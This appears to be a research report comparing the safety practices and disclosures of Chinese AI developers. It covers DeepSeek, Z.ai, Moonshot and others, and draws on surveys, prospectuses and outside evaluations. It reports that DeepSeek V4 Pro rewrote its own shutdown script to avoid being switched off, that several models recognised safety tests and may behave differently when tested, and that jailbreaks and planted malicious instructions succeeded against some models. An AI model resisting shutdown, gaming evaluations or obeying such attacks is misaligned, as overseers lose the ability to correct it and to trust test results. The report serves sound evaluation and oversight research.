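The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year cover only part of the new benchmark, and that nobody knows when CAICT will test the frontier risks fully. The announced categories ChinAI picked out include coding models, smartphones and agents, and none is obviously about pathogens. A model that went through CAICT's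 tests in 2026 may therefore have no record on biological risk.

The 2026 tests might reduce the anonymity. Chinese companies could register their models for testing in June and July, after which CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. A certificate naming a company would let graders give that company credit. The certified companies would still be a biased sample, because those that expect to do badly needn't register. A certificate without scores would also show only that a model had passed.

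China's industry ministry is also backing a separate benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts in July to help build it. The tests will cover six areas (content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness) and 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's filing standard also has 31 risks in five groups, so the new benchmark is probably built around the same list. If so, it could produce a large amount of new Chinese-language safety data with almost nothing on weapons or loss of control.

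### How much of the research companies do

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. The 2026 edition came out in July, according to AI Safety in China. It counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

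Twenty of those 28 groups are at universities. At most eight are at companies, and probably fewer, because Shanghai AI Lab, which is neither a university nor a company, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. That would be about six papers in a month like April 2026.

The count of groups doesn't show what share of the work companies do. One company group might publish more than three university groups, and some papers have authors from both. For example, Tsinghua University and Ant Group worked together on a security framework for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Company engineers can also make a model safer without writing a paper. But the figures suggest that a reader who cites the growth in Chinese safety research as evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba does is mostly citing work by universities.

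Some university research on companies' models is not part of those companies' own safety work. Peking University researchers found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could trap DeepSeek's R1 in endless reasoning. That discovery should not be credited to DeepSeek, though a fix by the company would be.

Shanghai AI Lab has probably done more than any company to show what a thorough public account would look like. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks. It also published results from its own evaluations, which Elmgren and colleagues contrast with the companies' unmet promises. A Chinese organisation can evidently publish such results without a national rule requiring it. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, though, because a state-backed laboratory has less to fear from investors and perhaps from officials.

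### Untranslated documents and uncounted ones

A document can be missing from a comparison because nobody has translated it, or because the graders can't or don't use it even in English. The full results of CAICT's coding tests came out in Chinese on 24 November 2025. AI Safety in China summarised them in English before February 2026, and ChinAI linked to a full translation of the report in March. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 Index on 3 June, so its staff had months to find an English version, but they still couldn't have assigned the ratings to companies.

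The table sorts the main Chinese sources, along with Xiaomi's English report, by what a grader would need in order to use them.

| Source | Available in English? | What a grader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's coding tests | Yes, after a delay | The names of the models |
| ByteDance's Seed department | Yes, the same day | Test results |
| TC260's report on AI agents | Summary | Evidence of what companies do |
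| Xiaomi's work on reward hacking | Yes, in the original | A place for Xiaomi in the comparison |
| Notices to users | Usually not | Details of tests |
| July 2025 disclosures on the industry pledge | Apparently not | A translation, and possibly details of tests |

English readers have access to more of this material than the language barrier would suggest. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises TC260's 90-page report on agents, and Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* covers the main points of a long CAICT report. But a handful of people write most of these summaries, and they choose documents about policy or national trends. A dull compliance report could contain the only description of a company's red-teaming and never be summarised in English.

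The July 2025 disclosures are probably the best use of a translator's time. They come from the companies themselves, and a translator could check in a few days whether they name any models, tests or results.

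## What companies have revealed to investors, journals and outside testers

Chinese developers sometimes disclose more than usual because a journal's reviewers, a stock exchange or someone else with leverage has asked them to. DeepSeek has also paid outsiders to test one of its models and let them publish the results. These disclosures give some idea of what else companies may be keeping private, but a test run only because a reviewer wanted one is little evidence that the company was already testing.

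### DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that contained little about safety. It also submitted a paper on the model to *Nature*. The reviewers wanted more information on safety, and DeepSeek added a safety report to the paper's supplement. *Nature* published the paper that September.

The supplement describes how DeepSeek screens conversations on its own service. A list of keywords flags risky messages, and another DeepSeek model then reviews the flagged conversations. The supplement also gives R1's results on six public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions DeepSeek wrote itself, covering subjects such as discrimination and crime. The company concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that the screening made it much safer. It also admitted that a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's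 safeguards, could make R1 produce plans for manufacturing explosives.

The screening probably predated the reviewers' request, because a public chatbot in China needs a keyword list to complete its filing. At least some of the testing took place after R1's launch, because DeepSeek compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a month after R1. DeepSeek may also have run tests before launch, but the supplement doesn't establish that.

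This case mostly supports the view that the hidden work concerns content. The tests measure how often R1 gives a harmful answer, not how much it could help someone trying to make a pathogen. The case is also evidence against the idea that being frank is too risky for Chinese companies, since DeepSeek told readers of a leading journal that its model could help people make explosives and went on releasing models.

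### The Hong Kong prospectuses

Z.ai and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To do so, each had to publish a prospectus, which tells investors about a company's business, finances and risks. A company can face legal claims over a misleading prospectus, so a prospectus is a more reliable source than a blog post. *AI Safety in China #25*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, described the two listings as opening "a new channel of visibility into AI safety narratives" at major developers.

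"Narratives" is a sensible word. Investors need to know what could cost them money, so a developer has good reason to explain that it depends on the CAC's approval, or that harmful outputs could lead to fines. It has much less reason to publish a model's score on a biological test. Lawyers also like to list every danger they can think of, because a warning protects the company if something goes wrong. A warning that criminals might misuse a model is therefore weak evidence that anyone has measured how much the model would help them.

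Figures for safety staff and spending would be more informative, particularly if an auditor had checked them. But companies usually report only total research spending, which combines the cost of making a model more capable with the cost of testing it. Investors can't tell from that total how many safety testers a company employs.

The companies made these disclosures because the law required them to. A prospectus mainly describes a business that already exists, so any safety practice in it probably predates the listing. Still, the prospectuses are weak evidence about the three views. They fit Lee's picture of companies that treat safety as a matter of compliance, but almost any company would write about safety that way in a document for investors.

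### What Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute

Z.ai's answers to the AI Safety Index survey are more useful because the Future of Life Institute asked about specific practices and published the replies. The table lists the answers that go beyond what Z.ai had made public elsewhere.

| Subject | Z.ai's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety staff | A "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and similar protections |
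| Version tested | The company released the same version of its flagship that went through the final safety evaluations |
| Training the model to do dangerous things | Tested before release, in the area of deception and autonomy |
| A model that exceeds the company's own risk limit | A written policy requires the company to tell a regulator, but not the public |
| Keeping a future human-level AI under control | An internal plan exists, which Z.ai has not published because the field is changing fast and solutions are uncertain |
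| Emergencies | All five of the measures on the institute's list |

Z.ai's answer on dangerous training is the most surprising. In this kind of test, a company trains a copy of its model to be good at something harmful and measures how good it gets. This matters for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can do the same. OpenAI answered that it had not run such a test on GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private, but had tested an earlier open-weight model this way for biological and cyber risks. Z.ai ticked none of the options for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. So Z.ai did some frontier testing that it hadn't published, but apparently left out the risks that are most relevant to test this way, given its own open-weight releases.

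Z.ai reported five emergency measures. It said it could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, and had tried this successfully in the past year. It had also tested a way of tightening safeguards quickly, held at least one live drill, and set up an incident plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock roster. The fifth measure is a 24-hour line to government agencies. These measures could help if Z.ai's own chatbot started giving dangerous answers, but the company can't roll back a copy of GLM that someone has already downloaded.

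Z.ai's policy on telling regulators is the clearest sign so far that some information about frontier risk might reach the government outside the filing system, as Zhang Linghan's remarks suggested. OpenAI said it had no written policy of this kind. But Z.ai also confirmed that it had no published safety framework, so outsiders can't tell what result would oblige it to notify regulators.

Z.ai apparently also monitors its own staff's use of its models by logging inputs and outputs, looking for abnormal activity and intervening when an output looks suspicious. The graders credited it with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation". The CAC's rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so no filing would have required this work.

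Most of these practices must have existed before companies received the survey, because the questions were about what a company had already done. The answers are self-reported, however, and some are only ticked boxes. It is also unclear which model they describe. The survey's section on outside testing listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's frontier model, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about newer models than the ones listed for them.

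Even so, this is the best evidence that safety work is undercounted. The institute had told companies not to send anything confidential, so Z.ai was willing for the public to know about its emergency drills and its fine-tuning test but hadn't told anyone. Neither fear of regulators nor a duty of secrecy explains that very well, and the company may just have seen no reason to write it up. Z.ai's answer about staff, however, supports the view that most of the hidden work concerns everyday harms. The survey asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and Z.ai described its team's work only as product safety.

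### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In November 2026 DeepSeek went further than any of this. It paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a full outside evaluation of its flagship model. The testers covered five areas and compared the model with the version DeepSeek had released in April, two Chinese rivals (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

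| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can help people find and exploit vulnerabilities, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may help with troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the best model tested |
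| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than the April version's; it avoids persuading people on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, but sometimes resists being shut down |

The biological tests are close to the virologists' hypothetical test on laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The AI Safety Index marked that cell "Not Mentioned" for V4, but a grader could now fill it in, at least for the August version. Concordia AI judged the model less dangerous than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas.

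#### With and without guardrails

Concordia tested the model both alone and with guardrails, which are extra protections that can block a dangerous request or answer. DeepSeek's guardrails run on its servers and don't come with the weights.

In tests of shutdown resistance, a model working on a task typically encounters a script that is about to switch it off and has the access needed to change that script. V4 Pro rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Guardrails cut the rate by about 70%, but anyone who runs the downloaded model gets the 40% rate unless they add their own protections.

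The precision of these percentages depends on the number of cases. With only 25 in each condition, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59% without guardrails and from 4% to 30% with them, so the ranges would overlap. With 250 in each, the ranges would narrow to about 34–46% and 9–17%.

A more awkward problem is that V4 Pro often seemed to realise it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaved better because it recognised the test, or too high if it treated the script as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. Concordia advises care in interpreting these results, which seems right. The finding isn't a complete outlier, however, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

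Jailbreaks did more damage. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its safety scores were roughly 40 to 65 points lower, out of 100, than on ordinary dangerous requests, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the model's scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology. Even that gain is smaller than the largest fall, so a skilled attacker could presumably still get a good deal of dangerous help from DeepSeek's own service.

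#### Whether DeepSeek's money matters

Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed to Concordia's fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and had no right to revise or veto the findings. These terms restrict the developer more than some American ones do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they had the final say over what their own model documents include about outside tests, and OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before publishing pre-release results.

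The payment could still have influenced the report. Concordia sells advice on AI safety and might hope for more work from DeepSeek or its competitors. DeepSeek also chose the evaluator and commissioned a report on the August model, which turned out to be much safer than the April one. But Concordia tested the April version as well, which makes it harder for DeepSeek to benefit from the timing. Concordia also reported that the model rewrites its own shutdown script, fails under determined attack and lags behind its rivals in refusing to manipulate people, which are unlikely findings for a paid advertisement.

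Access is a bigger limitation than money. Concordia used black-box testing, sending the model inputs through an interface and studying the outputs. OpenAI gave some of its outside testers a version that did not refuse requests. Concordia instead checked its capability-test logs for refusals, which reduces the chance that a refusal hid an ability but doesn't rule it out.

Black-box access also means Concordia could have done much of this work without DeepSeek's permission. The commission provided funding and showed that DeepSeek was willing to have bad results published. It didn't include access to DeepSeek's files, so it didn't reveal what tests the company had run itself.

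#### The gap between August and November

The number 0813 refers to 13 August, the date that NVIDIA's developer page *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026) gives for the model's release on Hugging Face. Concordia published its assessment on 25 November, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). By then, people had been able to download the model for 104 days, more than twice the median delay that SemiAnalysis found for late safety results.

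Some delay is reasonable, because careful testing takes weeks and the testers also had to examine four other models. But a report published after the weights can't influence the decision to release them, and DeepSeek can't take them back. Tencent's approach was better because outside testing came first. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test Hy4 before its release.

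#### What the test reveals about DeepSeek's earlier work

The assessment was new work by outsiders, so it isn't a sample of anything DeepSeek had been hiding, but it does contain two clues about earlier safety work.

DeepSeek's safety improved substantially between the April and August versions. That rarely happens by accident, so its engineers had probably worked on safety during those months, before any outside report appeared. DeepSeek's guardrails also did more against jailbreaks in biology than in any other area, although the CAC's written standard doesn't require any questions about pathogens. The company may have a general filter that happens to catch biological requests, or it may have built one specifically for them, which would be the kind of frontier work that the comparisons miss.

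The same results partly support the view that the low marks are fair. Whatever safety work DeepSeek had done by August, it had released a model whose safeguards failed under pressure, and the release did not include its best protections.

### The risk policy that went missing

Eight days after the assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on the most serious risks. The company places a new model in one of the policy's three tiers by comparing it with competitors' models in each area of risk.

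A model in the lowest tier, L1, is weaker than the best available open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after a normal evaluation. An L2 model matches or beats the best open-weight model but is weaker than the leading closed models. According to 程, DeepSeek must analyse how close an L2 model comes to certain red lines, test it without guardrails and get approval from an internal ethics committee. An L3 model matches the leading closed models, and DeepSeek can release its weights only if it has recorded a sufficient safety margin.

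V4 Pro 0813 would apparently have been an L1 model under the new policy, since Concordia found it less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area. DeepSeek could therefore have released it without a red-line analysis, even though the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases. A model's tier depends on how its capabilities compare with its rivals', so the threshold for extra scrutiny rises whenever another company releases a more dangerous model.

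At least one part of this system, the ethics committee, existed before DeepSeek first disclosed it in the summary. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts. China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology also set a minimum of seven members, so DeepSeek may have created the committee partly to comply with them. The policy can't be very old in its present form, because its red lines come from the second version of a framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, and the first version appeared only in July 2025.

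Under the policy, DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release, including a summary of its evaluations, any outside results and its reasons for releasing the model. But it records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the company does not commit to publishing the full analysis. For DeepSeek's most dangerous open models, the public might see the conclusion and a summary but not the most important evidence.

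观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, one day after publishing it. The article includes pictures of the page from both days, but it relies on copies saved by users and gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting a mistake or responding to speculation that it was about to abandon open weights. Either way, a grader who visited the site on 4 December could have concluded that DeepSeek had no policy.

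### Why the companies that disclose may be unusual

These cases show that some Chinese developers do frontier safety work beyond what they publish. Z.ai's fine-tuning test is one example, if the company's answer is true. The cases are much weaker evidence of how common such work is, because companies choose whether to disclose it, and those that do may differ from those that don't.

Companies with good safety practices may be more willing to talk about them. If Z.ai answered the institute's survey because it had drills and a safety team to report, we can't assume that Alibaba, which didn't answer, has the same. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company may seek an outside test when critics have embarrassed it. DeepSeek's report appeared about a month after other testers had found gaps in its model's safety. A competitor with safer models might have felt no need to pay for a test.

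A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Take the seven developers introduced at the start of the report, and ask how many have tested a flagship model for at least one frontier risk before releasing it. Tencent has, and Z.ai says it has. For the other five, suppose the answer is unknown, and call the fraction of them that have done so *f*. Then:

share of developers that have tested = 2/7 + (5/7 × *f*)

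If none of the five silent companies has tested (*f* = 0), the share is 29%. If half have, it is 64%, and if all have (*f* = 1), it is 100%. Assuming that the silent companies resemble Tencent and Z.ai means setting *f* to 1 without any evidence, while treating silence as proof of neglect means setting it to 0.

The reason for a disclosure affects how far it can be generalised. *Nature*'s reviewers would presumably have asked any developer about safety, and every company that lists in Hong Kong has to publish a prospectus. Companies that stay away from the journal or the exchange usually do so for reasons that have little to do with safety, so these disclosures should be fairly typical of similar companies, although they have mostly concerned content and compliance. The best evidence on frontier risk comes from the survey and Concordia's assessment, but companies could decline to take part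 in either, so that evidence may be less typical.

Comparing a company with its own earlier record avoids part of the problem. Before the survey, an outsider would have known almost nothing about Z.ai's emergency planning, and afterwards they knew of five measures. The earlier public record therefore undercounted Z.ai's work, whatever its competitors do. But it would be risky to assume that Alibaba, for example, must also have five unpublished measures. Z.ai is the only one of the seven that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so it had promised to do more about frontier risks than the others had, and may well have done more in private too.

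## What tests of the models can show

A company can ignore a survey and keep its test results private, but outsiders can still test the models it releases. If Chinese developers do a lot of safety work that nobody sees, some of it should affect how their models behave. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens should refuse more of them than a model without that training. Several organisations have run such tests on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and unlike CAICT, they usually name the models.

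### Which practices leave a trace

Only some kinds of safety work change a model or the service around it.

| Safety practice | What a tester might see |
|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Refusals, even from the downloaded model |
| Training it against people who try to get round its refusals | Refusals that survive jailbreaks |
| Adding filters on the company's servers | Blocked answers on the hosted service only |
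| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Poor answers on that subject |
| Testing for a dangerous ability and changing nothing | Nothing |
| Writing internal rules or holding emergency drills | Nothing |
| Deciding not to release a model | Nothing, because there is no model to test |

Good behaviour in tests is some evidence of safety work, but tests can't rule out work that left the model unchanged. If the virologists in the earlier example had found that the model knew much less than human experts, the company could reasonably have released it as it was, and no later test would show that they had evaluated it. Tests of the model also can't reveal the emergency drills that Z.ai described in its survey answers, or the staged release of GLM-5.3 that Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026.

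Content safety can be used to check whether tests of a model reveal unseen safety work, because companies certainly do content safety work and the results are mostly confidential. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. The 10% figure came from a version of ChatGLM that predated the Interim Measures of August 2023.

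A single early model can't establish that the rules caused the difference, and Pan and Xu don't claim they did. But anyone could have learned from these refusals, without seeing any filings, that Chinese developers were working hard on political content. A similar effort on weapons or hacking should be visible too.

### Requests for help with hacking and weapons

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has published the most detailed tests. In September 2025, it reported on three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

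CAISI isn't neutral. It has instructions to evaluate "adversary" AI, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates". But not all of its later findings were bad for Chinese companies.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when testers applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. No publicly available attack hijacked an agent built on the model. Z.ai had probably worked on these problems, which fits its statement that its Safety Center has staff working on jailbreak prevention. But it had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking, so its published results appear to understate its safety work.

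The same model did worse when the request didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks of turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack, with up to 300 messages for each, and it never refused. With only ten tasks, a model that refuses a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none. Security researchers also write attacks like these to find out how serious a flaw is, so Z.ai may have decided to allow them.

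GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison but many more than the American ones. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence about Z.ai's refusal training, but it does not show how much the model would help someone make a pathogen.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears to have had few safeguards against being used for hacking when it came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. The testers also had the model try to break into a simulated company network, a task that involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20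 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the targeted software, out of 41 | 0 | not given | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. This makes the missing safeguards more worrying, but the network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

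K3's zero in the second row is hard to interpret because a test of ability can't show whether a developer limited a model's skill on purpose. A company could produce such a result by removing hacking material from the training data, as Tencent did to some extent with Hy4. But K3 attempted the tasks, and Moonshot may have been unable to make it better at them.

### DeepSeek's brittle refusals

CAISI (2026) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, but published results only on its abilities and cost. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested the model's safeguards with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of attack on its safeguards that needed no special expertise succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area.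 These attacks only slightly reduced the model's abilities in biology, chemistry and coding.

V4 Pro refused all the weapons questions that FAR.AI asked it directly, even though the CAC's written standard doesn't require any questions about nerve agents. This is some evidence that Chinese companies' safety work covers more than forbidden content.

The jailbreak results suggest that DeepSeek had not done thorough safety work in private. One of the three attacks reused a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. The attack took about 15 minutes, and the jailbreak worked unchanged. A company that kept a list of public jailbreaks and tried them on each new model would have discovered before launch that this one worked. Either DeepSeek didn't make that simple check, or it did and released the model anyway. This is one of the few cases in which a model's behaviour is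 good evidence that a particular practice was missing or had no effect.

The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak worked on V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Chinese developers evidently differ a good deal, so a result for DeepSeek shouldn't count against the others. DeepSeek also looks weaker than Z.ai on these tests, and the AI Safety Index ranked the two in the same order. The index's grades may therefore reflect practice as well as disclosure, though two companies are too few to be sure.

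### Political questions compared with dangerous ones

If the hidden work mostly concerns content, Chinese models should refuse firmly on politics and less firmly on weapons. Researchers have clearly shown that these models treat Chinese politics differently from other topics, but it is much less clear how their handling of politics compares with their handling of dangers such as weapons.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government between requests.

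| Setting of the request | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| A fictional place | 29% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for petitions in Chinese cities. General caution can't explain the difference. The models also refused many requests to organise people in support of the government, so they seem to treat organising itself as sensitive.

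This design deals with the lack of systematic ways to tell safety refusals from political censorship, a problem described in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025). A model's overall refusal rate doesn't help much. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%). DeepSeek stood out only in what it refused, which often included questions about free speech or political persecution in China.

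Liu and colleagues also compared 58 pairs of requests, each matching a political request with another harmful one of similar severity. The gap between the refusal rates of Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way, about 24% of the assignments gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini made the difference disappear.

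Even a firmer result wouldn't have settled the question, because these political requests were for help with things like rigging elections or planning a coup, which a Western safety team might also train a model to refuse. The other requests came from a general collection of harmful instructions, not one focused on weapons.

Political refusals can also be easy to overcome. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues used software that reworded requests about authoritarian politics up to 64 times each, and it overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English. So a jailbreak that defeats V4 Pro's refusals on weapons doesn't show that DeepSeek cared less about weapons than about politics, because its refusal training may be weak on every subject.

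#### Chinese and English prompts

The language of a test can change the result. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only outright refusals would miss most of this difference. Pan and Xu, however, found that language made less difference than whether the model came from China.

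CAISI has not published a similar comparison for biology or hacking. If a company did most of its safety training in Chinese, a test in English could make its model look more dangerous than it is for Chinese users. The test would then undercount the company's safety work, although a model that refuses to discuss pathogens only in Chinese isn't very safe, since anyone can translate a question into another language.

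MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* could help here, because it tests models in Simplified Chinese on 12 kinds of hazard, including weapons capable of mass harm. But this early version doesn't name the models, and it leaves out one model each from Tencent, xAI and NVIDIA because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. Companies can evidently keep some test results from the public even when outsiders do the testing.

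### Filters that don't come with the download

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own servers. CAISI did the same in the 2025 DeepSeek tests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' additional filters switched on, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards in their weights. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal could get from each model, since a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude. But it is a poor measure of how much safety work each company does, because it leaves out whatever Z.ai has built on its own servers. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the companies' own services might give different results.

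DeepSeek isn't the only Chinese company with such filters. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 politically sensitive questions to five chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and watched the traffic between the chatbots and the user's computer (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). Some filters blocked the question, and others blocked the answer or the results of a web search. In some cases the service sent most of an answer to the user's computer before hiding it, so the model had produced an answer and a separate filter had blocked it.

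MLCommons' grades suggest that filters also help with topics other than politics. It tested two complete systems, which can include filters, and 13 models without filters. Both systems earned "Very Good", but only one of the models did, while ten earned "Good" and two earned "Fair". If filters made no difference, the chance that both systems would be among the three best would be about 3%. But two systems are a small sample, and outsiders can't tell whether either was Chinese.

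Missing filters can't explain all the bad results. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official programming interface, so its attacks got past whatever protections DeepSeek had put there. DeepSeek's chatbot may have had stronger ones. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so they presumably tested a hosted version. Moonshot could have added a filter against hacking to that version, but if it did, the filter didn't stop the tests. Concordia AI's commissioned assessment of DeepSeek's August model found that guardrails helped, so DeepSeek may have improved its protections after FAR.AI's report in May.

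### Models that recognise a test

Other Chinese models also seem to recognise when they are being tested, as DeepSeek V4 Pro often did in Concordia AI's tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Neo Research measured this with a test, originally developed by Anthropic, that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Neo Research attributed the change to the models' greater general ability.

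According to The Next Web, a model's score reflects how often it recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so all the bad behaviour comes from the remaining cases. Then:

rate of bad behaviour in real use = rate in the test ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

The table applies this to an imaginary test in which every model misbehaves 10% of the time.

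| Model | Share of tests recognised | Worst-case rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 12% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | nearly 80% | nearly 50% |

The correction is largest for the American model, so test awareness is not a reason to mark down Chinese models in particular. These shares also come from one kind of test. A model that recognises an elaborate story about its own shutdown as a test might not recognise a plain chemistry question as one.

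A model's awareness that it is being tested mostly casts doubt on good results. GLM-5.2 may refuse a malicious request because the test's wording seems artificial. But a model that knows it is being tested has little apparent reason to help with a cyberattack it normally refuses, though it might if it considers the exercise harmless. The findings of weak refusals in V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are therefore somewhat more trustworthy than the findings of strong refusals in GLM-5.2.

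The problem also affects the private tests at issue here. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told Chow that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model once it gets deployed". Officials who saw an excellent score on a loss-of-control test in a company's confidential filing would have to ask whether the model had recognised the test.

### Refusals learned from another model

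Developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the stronger model refuses questions about nerve agents, the new model may learn to refuse them too, even if nobody at its developer has thought about chemical weapons. A tester would then credit that developer with another company's safety work.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that DeepSeek R1's refusals on politically charged questions pass to models distilled from it. Refusals about weapons can probably spread in the same way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weaker hacking skills, but K3 evidently hadn't acquired a habit of refusing to hack, so a distilled model doesn't necessarily inherit the original model's refusals.

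V4 Pro's results are roughly what I would expect from inherited refusals. It refused every obviously harmful request but complied once the requests were disguised, as if it had learned to imitate refusals without being trained to resist attacks. However, a company that did only a little refusal training of its own could get the same results, and FAR.AI's tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

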